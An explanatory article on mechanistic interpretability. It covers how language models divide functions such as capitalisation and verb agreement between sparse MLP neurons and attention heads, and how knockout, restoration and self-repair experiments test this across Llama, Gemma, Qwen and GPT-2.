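# How language models divide functions between sparse neurons and attention heads, and whether model families differ

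## What do neurons and attention heads do inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current models of this kind are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer computes with two sorts of component: attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another, and neurons, which work on whatever has arrived at a single place. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network through its parts, and one of its open questions is how particular functions fall between heads and neurons. Putting a capital letter at the start of a sentence is such a function. So is following *an* with a word that begins with a vowel, or choosing *are* rather than *is*. A function of that size might depend on a handful of neurons,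 on a handful of heads, or on both, and the answer might differ between model families such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and EleutherAI's Pythia. (Models in one family share an architecture, a tokeniser and a training recipe.)

### Tokens and the residual stream

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *the* and *The* are usually separate tokens, so capitalising a word means choosing a different token.

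The model looks up a vector for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model that interpretability researchers often use, this vector has 4,096 numbers. It is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to.

The stream then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has an attention block, which holds the heads, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network"), which holds the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the effect of layer $i$ as

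$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the attention block and $m$ the output of the MLP block. "Reading" in this literature means multiplying the current vector by learned weights, and "writing" means adding a new vector to it. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel, in which information persists unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more learned matrix, which yields a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

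Because the stream is a sum, researchers can break the final vector into the contributions of single heads and neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this additive structure crucial in their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. It also permits knockouts, in which researchers remove one contribution and see which predictions change. The equation omits the rescaling that each block applies to the stream before reading it. Because of this rescaling, removing one term slightly alters how later components read all the others.

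### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Write $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$. The head first computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ for every position up to the current one, position $i$. It then takes a weighted sum of those value vectors, and finally multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

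The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. They come from two more learned matrices. One turns the current position into a "query", and the other turns each available position into a "key". A position gets a large weight when its key matches the query well.

One test sentence from Arora and colleagues begins *The athlete that the managers like*, and the next word should be *does*, to agree with *athlete*. Suppose that a head at *like* gives weight 0.8 to *athlete* and 0.2 to *managers* (the numbers are invented). It adds $W_O(0.8\,v_{athlete} + 0.2\,v_{managers})$ to the stream at *like*, where $v$ stands for a value vector. If the value vectors carry grammatical number, the stream there now holds mostly "singular", and later components can use that to pick the verb. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, separately from what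 it copies, which depends on the value and output matrices.

### Neurons, plain and gated

The MLP block takes the vector at one position, computes a long list of hidden values from it, and converts that list back into a vector of the original width. A neuron is one entry in the list. In the older, plain design, for which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the formula, a neuron has an input vector $w_{in}$, an output vector $w_{out}$ and a constant $b$:

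$$n = \sigma(w_{in}\cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = n\, w_{out}$$

The function $\sigma$ lets positive numbers through and shrinks negative ones toward zero. The simplest version, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and GELU is a smoother version. After training, $w_{out}$ is fixed, and only the multiplier $n$, the neuron's activation, changes from token to token. Whatever its input, the neuron can therefore only add a multiple of $w_{out}$ to the stream. GPT-2 and Pythia have plain neurons of this kind.

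Llama, Gemma and Qwen have gated ones. The design goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and gives each neuron a second input vector, $w_{gate}$. The activation is now a product of two numbers:

$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\times(w_{in}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Shazeer calls SiLU Swish, and Gemma uses GELU instead of SiLU. If a neuron has $w_{gate}\cdot x = 2$ and $w_{in}\cdot x = -1.5$, SiLU turns the 2 into $2 \times 0.881 \approx 1.76$, and the activation is $1.76 \times (-1.5) \approx -2.64$. The neuron therefore subtracts $2.64\,w_{out}$ from the stream. A ReLU neuron cannot subtract its output vector, because its activation is never negative. With a gate input of $-1$ and the same second factor, SiLU gives about $-0.27$, and the product of the two negatives is a small positive activation of about 0.40. With a gate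 input of $-6$, the activation is only about 0.02.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate the product with a neuron whose gate vector matches "the next word should be a verb" and whose input and output vectors both match the word *review*. When a verb is due and the stream already points toward *review*, the neuron strengthens that prediction. If the stream points away from *review*, the neuron pushes it further away.

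In Shazeer's tests on models of equal parameter count, the error on held-out text (log-perplexity) was 1.636 with SiLU gating, compared with 1.677 with ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have since adopted the design, and describes the reasons for its success as still poorly understood.

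### What each component can reach

The most important difference between the two formulas is that the head's sums over positions, while the neuron's uses only $x$, the stream at the neuron's own position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), an analysis of Llama-style models, also describes attention as exchanging information across positions and the feed-forward block as operating on each position independently.

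Without attention heads, a transformer cannot use context. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers and observe that it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as *Obama* after *Barack*. Adding MLP blocks would give it neurons that could compute something elaborate from *Barack*, but they would have no access to earlier tokens.

Neurons can also contribute to functions that need context, because they can read what a head has written into the stream at the current position. Even neurons in the same layer as the head can do this, since the attention block usually comes first within a layer. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report an example from Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. The prompt describes malware that disguises itself as *Delta.exe* and breaks off at *should check the*.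 The intact model continues with *Delta*, with a probability that rounds to 1. When seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 are knocked out, its top prediction becomes *location*, at 0.85. Those neurons could not read the file name from its earlier position, so either a head had already brought the name forward or the neurons prepared the stream so that a later head would fetch it. Shilov and colleagues did not test how the neurons interact with heads, so either explanation is possible.

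The same reasoning applies to capital letters. A neuron at a full stop can make capitalised tokens more likely using only the full stop itself. An attention head has to bring in information from earlier tokens to distinguish the end of a sentence from an abbreviation, or to reflect whether the writer has been using capitals at all. The architecture sets these limits, but a trained model could divide the work in several ways within them, and only experiments can show which it uses.

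### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on neurons often call them sparse, and the word covers three claims that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that few neurons fire on a given token. In a ReLU model, this can be checked by counting zero activations. Gated neurons are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest activations in each layer, set the rest to zero, and found the highest share of zeros at which the model retained 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks. The share was about 52% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 50% in the one-billion-parameter model to 74% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Size alone can evidently change the share by more than the gap between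 Llama and Qwen, so the share is a poor guide to differences between families.

A related claim is that a model needs few neurons to keep its loss low, where loss is its average error in predicting text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. (This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs and every token passes through a few of them.) The gap between 92% and 52% doesn't show that Qwen and Llama differ, because the two teams tested different kinds of model and used different measures and tolerances. The activations that are kept also change each time, so neither number describes a fixed set of neurons, and a great many neurons may be used over a long text.

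The claim relevant to the division of functions is that only a few neurons *matter for a behaviour*, and that they are the same few whenever the behaviour occurs. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after *an*. After *Diagnostic services play an*, the model's top prediction is *essential*, but without the six neurons it is *crucial*. Those six layers contain 86,016 neurons. When Shilov and colleagues zeroed all of them except the six and four others that are influential on a large share of all prompts, the predictions after *an* mostly survived. The other 26 layers and all the attention heads kept running, so the result shows how few neurons the function needs in those six layers, but not how many heads it needs.

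Here, sparse neurons are a small set of neurons that accounts for most of a particular effect, so any claim about them needs to specify the effect and the size of the set. For subject-verb agreement in the same model, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. That set is still sparse, although it is more than thirty times the size of the *an* group.

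### How many neurons make a head?

Heads and neurons differ greatly in size, so comparing their counts is misleading. The dimensions the Llama Team gives for the 8B model allow a direct comparison of size. Each head works with vectors of 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 numbers. To save memory, each group of four heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix, so the table counts a quarter of each matrix toward a head's size.

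| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 32 | 14,336 |
| Number in 32 layers | 1,024 | 458,752 |
| Weights of its own | query and output: 2 × 4,096 × 128 = 1,048,576 | gate, input and output vectors: 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 |
| Portion of shared weights | key and value: 2 × 4,096 × 128 ÷ 4 = 262,144 | none |
| Weights per unit | 1,310,720 | 12,288 |

One attention head has about 107 times as many parameters as one neuron (1,310,720 versus 12,288). The ratio falls to 85 if the matrices that heads share are left out, and rises to 171 if they are counted in full for every head. Comparing outputs gives a similar ratio, since a neuron can write along one direction of the residual stream and a head can write along up to 128.

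A finding about five heads is therefore very different from a finding about five neurons. Five heads hold as many weights as about 530 neurons and make up 0.5% of the model's heads, while five neurons make up only 0.001% of its neurons. Comparing equal percentages isn't fair either, because the neurons together hold about 5.6 billion weights and the heads about 1.3 billion. Knocking out 1% of each removes about four times as many weights from the MLP blocks as from the attention heads.

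Parameter count is a crude measure of importance, since a small component can have a large effect, but it does change how some results look. The six *an* neurons have 73,728 weights in total, about an eighteenth as many as one head. The 200 neurons for verb agreement have slightly fewer weights than two heads, and the true figure may be lower because Arora and colleagues count a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions.

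## How do knockout and restoration show what a component does?

Researchers find out what a component does by changing its activity while the model runs and measuring how the next-token probabilities change, since size alone does not reveal function. In a *knockout* (many papers write "ablation"), they remove the component's contribution. In a *restoration*, they put its original activity back, or keep it while removing the components around it. Each term covers several operations, which support different conclusions.

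### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know which components capitalise the first word of a sentence. It starts with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the thing under study:

- *The bus was late.* (next word: *We*)
- *The bus was late;* (next word: *we*)

The choice of prompt pair determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt *The Colosseum is in*. Inserting activity from *The Louvre is in* picks out components that process the landmark, while inserting activity from an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that represent the language. The experiment misses components that respond the same way to both prompts in a pair. The bus pair could therefore reveal a neuron that responds to full stops, but it would miss one that promotes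 capitals after any punctuation mark.

The team also needs a number to track. The usual choice is the margin between the two answers, with natural logarithms:

$$G = \log p(\textit{We}) - \log p(\textit{we})$$

When $G = 4.0$, *We* is about 55 times as probable as *we*. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than raw probability because components add to token scores, which the model converts into probabilities only at the end. A component that adds 2 to a token's score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the token already was.

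Knocking out every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 458,752 runs per prompt, so researchers first rank the candidates with an attribution score. Shilov and colleagues use

$$a = \left|\, h \,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation, $\hat y$ is the model's top prediction for prompt $x$, and the derivative is the rate at which the prediction's log-probability changes with $h$. The product estimates how far the log-probability would move if $h$ went to zero. A neuron with activation 3.0 and derivative 0.2 scores 0.6. A single backward pass through the network yields the scores for all neurons at once, but the estimate assumes a straight-line response, and real responses curve. As a check, Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons on arithmetic prompts. Their top 40 included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that an earlier team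 had tied to arithmetic by another method. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use a refined version of the score, and only to generate hypotheses, which they then test by intervention.

The team now knocks out the top candidates together, on prompts not used in the ranking, and records the margin. It then restores them and checks whether the margin comes back. It also knocks out random sets of the same size from the same layers to learn how much damage any set of that size would do.

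### What to put in place of the missing activity

A knockout always inserts some value, and the choice matters.

*Zero knockout* sets the activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda object that zero has no special meaning for most components. If a neuron's activation is near 2.0 on almost every token, the later layers have adapted to that constant during training, and zeroing the neuron removes the constant along with any information. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, describes zero knockout as "OOD (out of distribution) by construction", meaning that it inherently creates states unlike those the model normally produces.

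*Mean knockout* replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes the variation. The average may be a value that the component never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half of all tokens and 4 on the other half would be set to 2. The choice of texts also matters. If researchers average only over sentence endings, the average itself contains the signal for a capital letter, so the knockout removes very little.

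*Resample knockout* inserts the value from another input, such as the semicolon prompt. That value occurs naturally, though perhaps never together with the rest of the current state. The result depends heavily on which other input is used. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared knockout methods on the individual numbers that heads compute before their output matrix. They replaced a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, which predicted 60% of next tokens correctly when intact. Accuracy fell to 50% with mean values and 48% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Much of that extra damage probably comes from noise. These figures therefore show the risk of resampling from random inputs, since a well-chosen minimal pair would disturb the model far less.

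Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three methods on one scale. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the original prompt, $m$ the midpoint between its activations on the two prompts of a pair, and $v$ the value that the researcher inserts. Their dose, slightly rearranged, is

$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron is intact. At $\lambda = 0$ it no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the contrasting prompt. For example, if a neuron had activation 3.0 after the full stop and 1.0 after the semicolon, the midpoint $m$ would be 2.0. Zeroing the neuron would then give a dose of $\lambda = -2$, twice as far from the midpoint as the semicolon value. If the semicolon value were −1.0 instead, the midpoint would be 1.0 and zeroing would give $\lambda = -0.5$, a smaller change than swapping in the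 semicolon value. Part of any difference in damage between two zeroed neurons can therefore come from the difference in dose. The same problem affects comparisons between heads and neurons.

### Three operations called restoration

One kind of restoration puts *clean activity into a damaged run*. The team saves a component's activity on the full-stop prompt, inserts it while the model runs on the semicolon prompt, and checks whether the preference for *We* returns. In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a later neuron combines the two words and promotes *Prize*. If random words replace *Nobel* and *Peace*, restoring the neuron alone brings *Prize* back, because its saved activity already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since *Peace* is still missing. Knockouts on the intact prompt would detect both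 components. So even when restoring a late neuron succeeds, earlier heads may have been essential. A failed restoration is also ambiguous, because the clean value may be incompatible with the damaged context, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Shilov and colleagues instead keep a set of candidate neurons and remove all the other neurons in the same layers, as they did with the six *an* neurons. If the model still makes the same predictions, the candidates are enough to supply what the neurons in those layers contribute. But if those neurons contribute nothing to a prompt, any set would pass, even an empty one. Shilov and colleagues therefore also require that the prediction changes when they remove all the neurons in those layers, including the candidates.

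The remaining operation *swaps in activity from a contrasting input*. The team inserts semicolon activity into the full-stop run and checks whether the model now favours *we*. The procedure is the same as a resample knockout, but researchers classify it differently. Heimersheim and Nanda treat it as a test of necessity, since it can break the original behaviour, while Yao and colleagues treat it as a test of sufficiency, since it can produce the opposite behaviour.

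These tests can give conflicting results for a single component. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes an attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matters for arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the head's clean activity at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from its knockout. However, the head evidently carried some broad context that the model needs, and not the choice between addition and subtraction. When Quirke moved its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. Without this second swap as a control, the first would have seemed to show that the head carries the choice of operation.

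### Formulas for necessity and sufficiency

Necessity is how much of a behaviour disappears when researchers knock out a component, and sufficiency is how much of that behaviour the component preserves, restores or transfers by itself. They measure both in two main ways.

The first compares whole probability distributions, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

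Here $p$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens $t$, and $q$ is the distribution after the intervention. Zero means no change. For a candidate set $C$ in layers $S$, Shilov and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Nec} = D_{KL}(p \parallel p^{-C}), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = D_{KL}(p \parallel p^{C|S}), \qquad \mathrm{LayerNec} = D_{KL}(p \parallel p^{-S})$$

where $p^{-C}$ is the distribution without the candidates, $p^{C|S}$ the distribution when only the candidates remain in those layers, and $p^{-S}$ the distribution when they go too. (The few neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts stay in place in the last two.) A set passes on a prompt if Nec and LayerNec are at least 0.7 and Suff is at most 0.2. The sufficiency score measures a distance from the intact model, so a *low* value is good. The six *an* neurons passed on these terms.

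Yao and colleagues use the margin instead. If $G^b$ is the average margin on the original prompts and $G^s$ the average on the contrasting ones, then

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

The arrows show whether the activity of $C$ is replaced by its average or by its value on the contrasting prompt. Suppose the capitalisation margin is 4.0 after a full stop and −2.0 after a semicolon, where the model prefers *we*. If a mean knockout reduces the margin from 4.0 to 1.0, necessity is $(4-1)/4 = 0.75$. If a swap also reduces it to 1.0, sufficiency is $(4-1)/(4+2) = 0.5$. Higher scores are better on both measures. However, a swap that erased the preference, leaving a margin of 0, would score $4/6 \approx 0.67$ for sufficiency without making the model choose *we*. If the two original margins were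 equal and opposite, such a swap would score 0.5.

One of the two forms can also show a large change when the other shows none. Suppose the intact model gives *We* a probability of 0.55, *we* 0.01 and all other tokens together 0.44, and a knockout changes these to 0.11, 0.002 and 0.888. If the other tokens all rise in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.59, a large change. But *We* is still 55 times as probable as *we*, so the margin is unchanged. The knockout affected the choice of word but not capitalisation. For a narrow function like this one, the margin is the better guide, and the KL divergence is useful for detecting side effects.

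### Neurons, heads or both: a worked example

Return to the bus prompt, with an intact margin of 4.0 for *We*. The team has chosen a set of neurons and a set of heads. It knocks out the neurons, then the heads, then both. The interaction term is the joint damage minus the two separate damages:

$$I = D_{both} - D_{neurons} - D_{heads}$$

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for pairs of components and extends it to larger groups. All the numbers in this table are invented.

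| Margin without neurons | Margin without heads | Margin without both | Interaction term | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 − 3.0 − 3.0 = −3.0 | Chain |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +2.5 | Redundancy |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 − 1.0 − 2.0 = 0 | Separate contributions that add |

In a chain, the heads might bring information to the full stop and the neurons turn it into a preference for capitals. Removing either set lowers the margin by 3.0, and removing both lowers it no further. With redundancy, either set can produce nearly all of the effect alone, so the margin shows a large drop only when both are removed. In the additive case, the neurons contribute 1.0 and the heads 2.0, whether or not the other set is present. The margin left over in each row comes from components outside both sets.

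Single knockouts cannot distinguish these arrangements. A margin of 3.5 after each knockout fits redundancy, but it also fits two minor contributions of 0.5 each. In that case, the joint knockout would leave 3.0, and most of the function would lie elsewhere. A margin of 1.0 after each knockout fits a chain, but it also fits contributions that add, in which case the joint margin would be −2.0 and the model would score *we* higher. In the redundant case, a team that knocked out only the neurons, or only the heads, would report that they hardly matter for capitals.

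An interaction term of −3.0 does not indicate which set comes first in the chain, but restoration can help. If the heads feed the neurons, holding the neurons at their clean activity should bring the margin back to about 4.0 even with the heads knocked out, but holding the heads at their clean activity cannot make up for missing neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why both kinds of test are needed. When two components must work together, knocking out either one has an effect, but restoring only one in a damaged run does not. When either component is enough, restoring one has an effect, but knocking out only one does not. Real results will also be less tidy than the table because neurons respond nonlinearly and each block rescales the stream before reading it, and these effects alone may produce a small interaction term.

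### When later components compensate

Gong and colleagues found a real example of the redundant row in GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 models. They used prompts such as *Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to*, where the answer is *Mary*. Three heads copy the correct name into the prediction. Removing all three lowered the margin for *Mary* over *John* only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team removed the eight as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate damages. The team also froze the eight at their original outputs after removing the three. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which confirmed that the eight had been compensating for the missing heads.

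Researchers call this *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it for factual recall. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. They also found that late MLP layers often lower the probability of the model's top prediction, and lower it less when the attention layers that promote that prediction are missing. This matters for dividing functions between heads and neurons, because part of what a knocked-out head contributed reappears as a change in the neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this work as finding that compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, knocking out a capitalisation head that added 3.0 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.9.

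Self-repair occurs in more than one task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads on ordinary text in several models and found that it was imperfect and noisy, and that a small set of "erasure" neurons was responsible for part of it. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 units of repair in the answer's margin, of which 0.51 came from remaining components that contributed more than before.

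Ahmad and colleagues argue that a knockout removes opposition already present in the intact model, whereas the usual description is that backup components become active after the damage. They gradually varied the signal in one or two important neurons, in four models that judged statements true or false, and measured the effect on later components. In 68 of 81 cases, the later component's contribution changed linearly as the signal shrank, with no sign of a switch. A late neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it opposed the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model but supported it by 3.9 when the researchers reversed the signal.

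The disagreement affects how to look for backups. If they always respond in proportion, small changes to an intact model should expose them. If some are completely dormant, no measurement of single components in the intact model can distinguish them from irrelevant components, as Gong and colleagues prove with a constructed case. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the *Mary and John* task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the linear pattern. Results from two tasks, each with some exceptions, do not rule out dormant backups. Either way, a single knockout measures the component's contribution minus whatever the rest of the model compensates for.

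A set of components can also be sufficient but barely necessary without any compensation by other components. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained a simple classifier to tell human writing from AI writing using 9,216 numbers taken from BERT, an older model that encodes text but does not generate it. They call these numbers neurons, but they are entries of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP. A selection procedure picked 53 to 92 of them for each of six AI text generators. Swapping the selected set's values from AI texts into human texts flipped the classifier's verdict 10 to 16 times as often as swapping random sets did. But replacing the same set with its average values lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five generators, and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere.

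The sufficiency claim is weaker than the ratio suggests, because the swap flipped only 1% to 8% of the texts. Better evidence comes from new classifiers that used only 45 to 62 consistently selected numbers and still reached 87% to 97% accuracy, compared with 91% to 99% for classifiers that used all 9,216. The knockout result makes sense because the researchers edited the numbers after BERT had finished computing, so the edits could not affect any later layer, and because the classifier had more than 9,000 other inputs, many of which carried the same information.

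### Selected sets against random sets

Ranking neurons by attribution score selects for large effects, so the top-ranked set can far outperform a random set even if no neuron is specialised. Suppose the effects of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons on some margin followed a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of one unit, and no neuron had a special role. The 100 neurons with the largest positive effects would average about 3.75 units each, or 375 together if the effects add. A random 100 would typically total within about 10 units of zero, so the selected set's effect would be almost forty times as large.

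A random control therefore tests only whether any set of that size would have the same effect. This still rules out some mistakes. When Shilov and colleagues knocked out six random neurons instead of the *an* group, most predictions hardly changed. A stronger control uses sets that do similar damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three name-copying heads in damage, effect on the output and depth. They then tried to locate the eight backup heads by looking for components that became more important after each knockout. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the real trio scored about 0.94 and the matched trios averaged 0.40, a difference that the amount of damage could not explain.

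We learn more about a selected set of components from how much of the whole effect it accounts for, whether it does so on new prompts, and whether changing it affects other abilities.

### Damage that reaches every task

A knockout can make a model fail at a task even if the component isn't specific to that task. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while knocking out three neurons cumulatively. The probability of *Paris* was 0.74 with one neuron knocked out, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with all three. By then the model could no longer produce language, so the drop doesn't show that the three neurons store a fact about France. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, had risen from about 8 to about 22,000.

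The same thing happened in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, where knocking out three neurons raised perplexity from 10.2 to about 22,400. Scores on seven benchmarks, covering knowledge, coding, mathematics and instruction following, all fell to zero. In a knockout test, any function, including capitalisation, would appear to depend on those three neurons.

Qin and colleagues also tested every subset of four such neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found an extreme interaction. Perplexity was 17.9 before any were removed, between 18.1 and 18.5 with any one missing, and at most 24.9 with any three missing. Without all four, it was about 1.6 million. The increases in average loss per token from removing each neuron alone add up to 0.09, while removing all four together increases it by 11.4, about 126 times as much. In the 70-billion-parameter models, ranking neurons by gradient missed the critical set,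 and knocking out the top 1,000 neurons in that ranking raised perplexity only modestly. Gradient scores estimate the effect of changing one neuron slightly, so they can overlook neurons that matter only together.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found similar "keystone neurons" by looking for units that are strongly active on every kind of prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of them cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 71% to zero, and accuracy on mathematics, coding and multilingual problems also fell to zero. Zeroing a random set of the same size left MMLU accuracy at 71%. In Qwen3-8B, however, zeroing one random set lowered the score on a mathematics test from 94% to 64%, so a single random set is a poor baseline. Replacing the keystone activations with their average values caused an equally complete collapse, so the loss of those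 averages does not explain the effect of zeroing.

Both teams' results show that a small set of neurons with a huge effect need not be specialised, and that one general measure may miss the effect. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the keystone set brought all four benchmark scores to zero, while perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. The results do not show that MLP neurons matter more than heads. Both teams use "neuron" to mean more than the hidden units of an MLP. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of any weight matrix, including those of the attention heads, and Qin and colleagues distinguish neurons in an MLP's gate, input and output matrices.

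Quirke's search for heads included such a check. It ranked each head by how much knocking it out damaged performance on one type of problem, minus the worst damage to any other type. For clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, knocking out the best five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88. The largest drop on any other type of problem was 0.49, about a quarter as much. The five heads matter more for clock arithmetic than for anything else in the test, but they are not exclusive to it, even though they were chosen for their selectivity.

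## How do language models handle capital letters?

"Capitalisation" covers several functions, so a knockout experiment has to specify which one it tests. A model has to link *paris*, *Paris* and *PARIS* to the same city, although they are different tokens. It also has to represent which spelling the user typed, since capitals can signal a name or emphasis. When it generates text, it has to continue the existing casing style and capitalise names and the starts of sentences. Different components could perform each of these functions. Conclusions about them drawn from the formulas for heads and neurons are inferences, not experimental results.

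### What each job requires

To recognise a word in any case, a model has to learn a connection that the tokeniser does not supply. *UniCase* (2020) points out that each token has only one embedding, the vector with which it enters the model, so *Paris* and *paris* begin as two separate vectors. Training may still make them similar. Suppose that they are $c+u$ and $c-u$, where $c$ is what the two spellings share, $u$ marks the capital, and $c$ and $u$ are at right angles. A neuron with input vector $c$ computes

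$$c\cdot(c+u) = c\cdot(c-u) = |c|^2$$

and responds equally to both spellings. A neuron with input vector $u$ gets $|u|^2$ from *Paris* and $-|u|^2$ from *paris*, so it responds to the case and not to the word. Neither neuron needs help from a head.

That works only while each spelling is a single token. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) lists how several tokenisers handle capitals. Llama 3's keeps *running* whole but splits *RUNNING* into *RUN* and *NING*, while Gemma 2's keeps *RUNNING* whole. Llama 3's also splits *UNBELIEVABLY* into *UN*, *BEL*, *IE*, *V*, *AB* and *LY*. A neuron at *LY* has no access to the five earlier pieces until attention heads move information about them to that position. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement for the phrase *social security*, where a head supplies *social*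 from the previous position and a neuron combines it with *security*, the current token. *RUN* and *NING* would need one such step, and a word in six pieces would need more.

A token's own embedding already encodes its case. Detecting that a word stands out is harder because it depends on the case of the surrounding words. In *please DO NOT reply*, the capitals signal emphasis because the other words are in lowercase, but in a notice printed entirely in capitals they carry no emphasis. An attention head therefore has to bring in information about other tokens before a neuron can respond to the contrast.

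Continuing a capitalization style also depends on earlier tokens, except inside a split word, where the current token may be enough. For example, a neuron at *RUN* can promote *NING* over *ning* without using earlier tokens. Between words, the model needs a record of the casing so far, which attention heads could supply in two ways.

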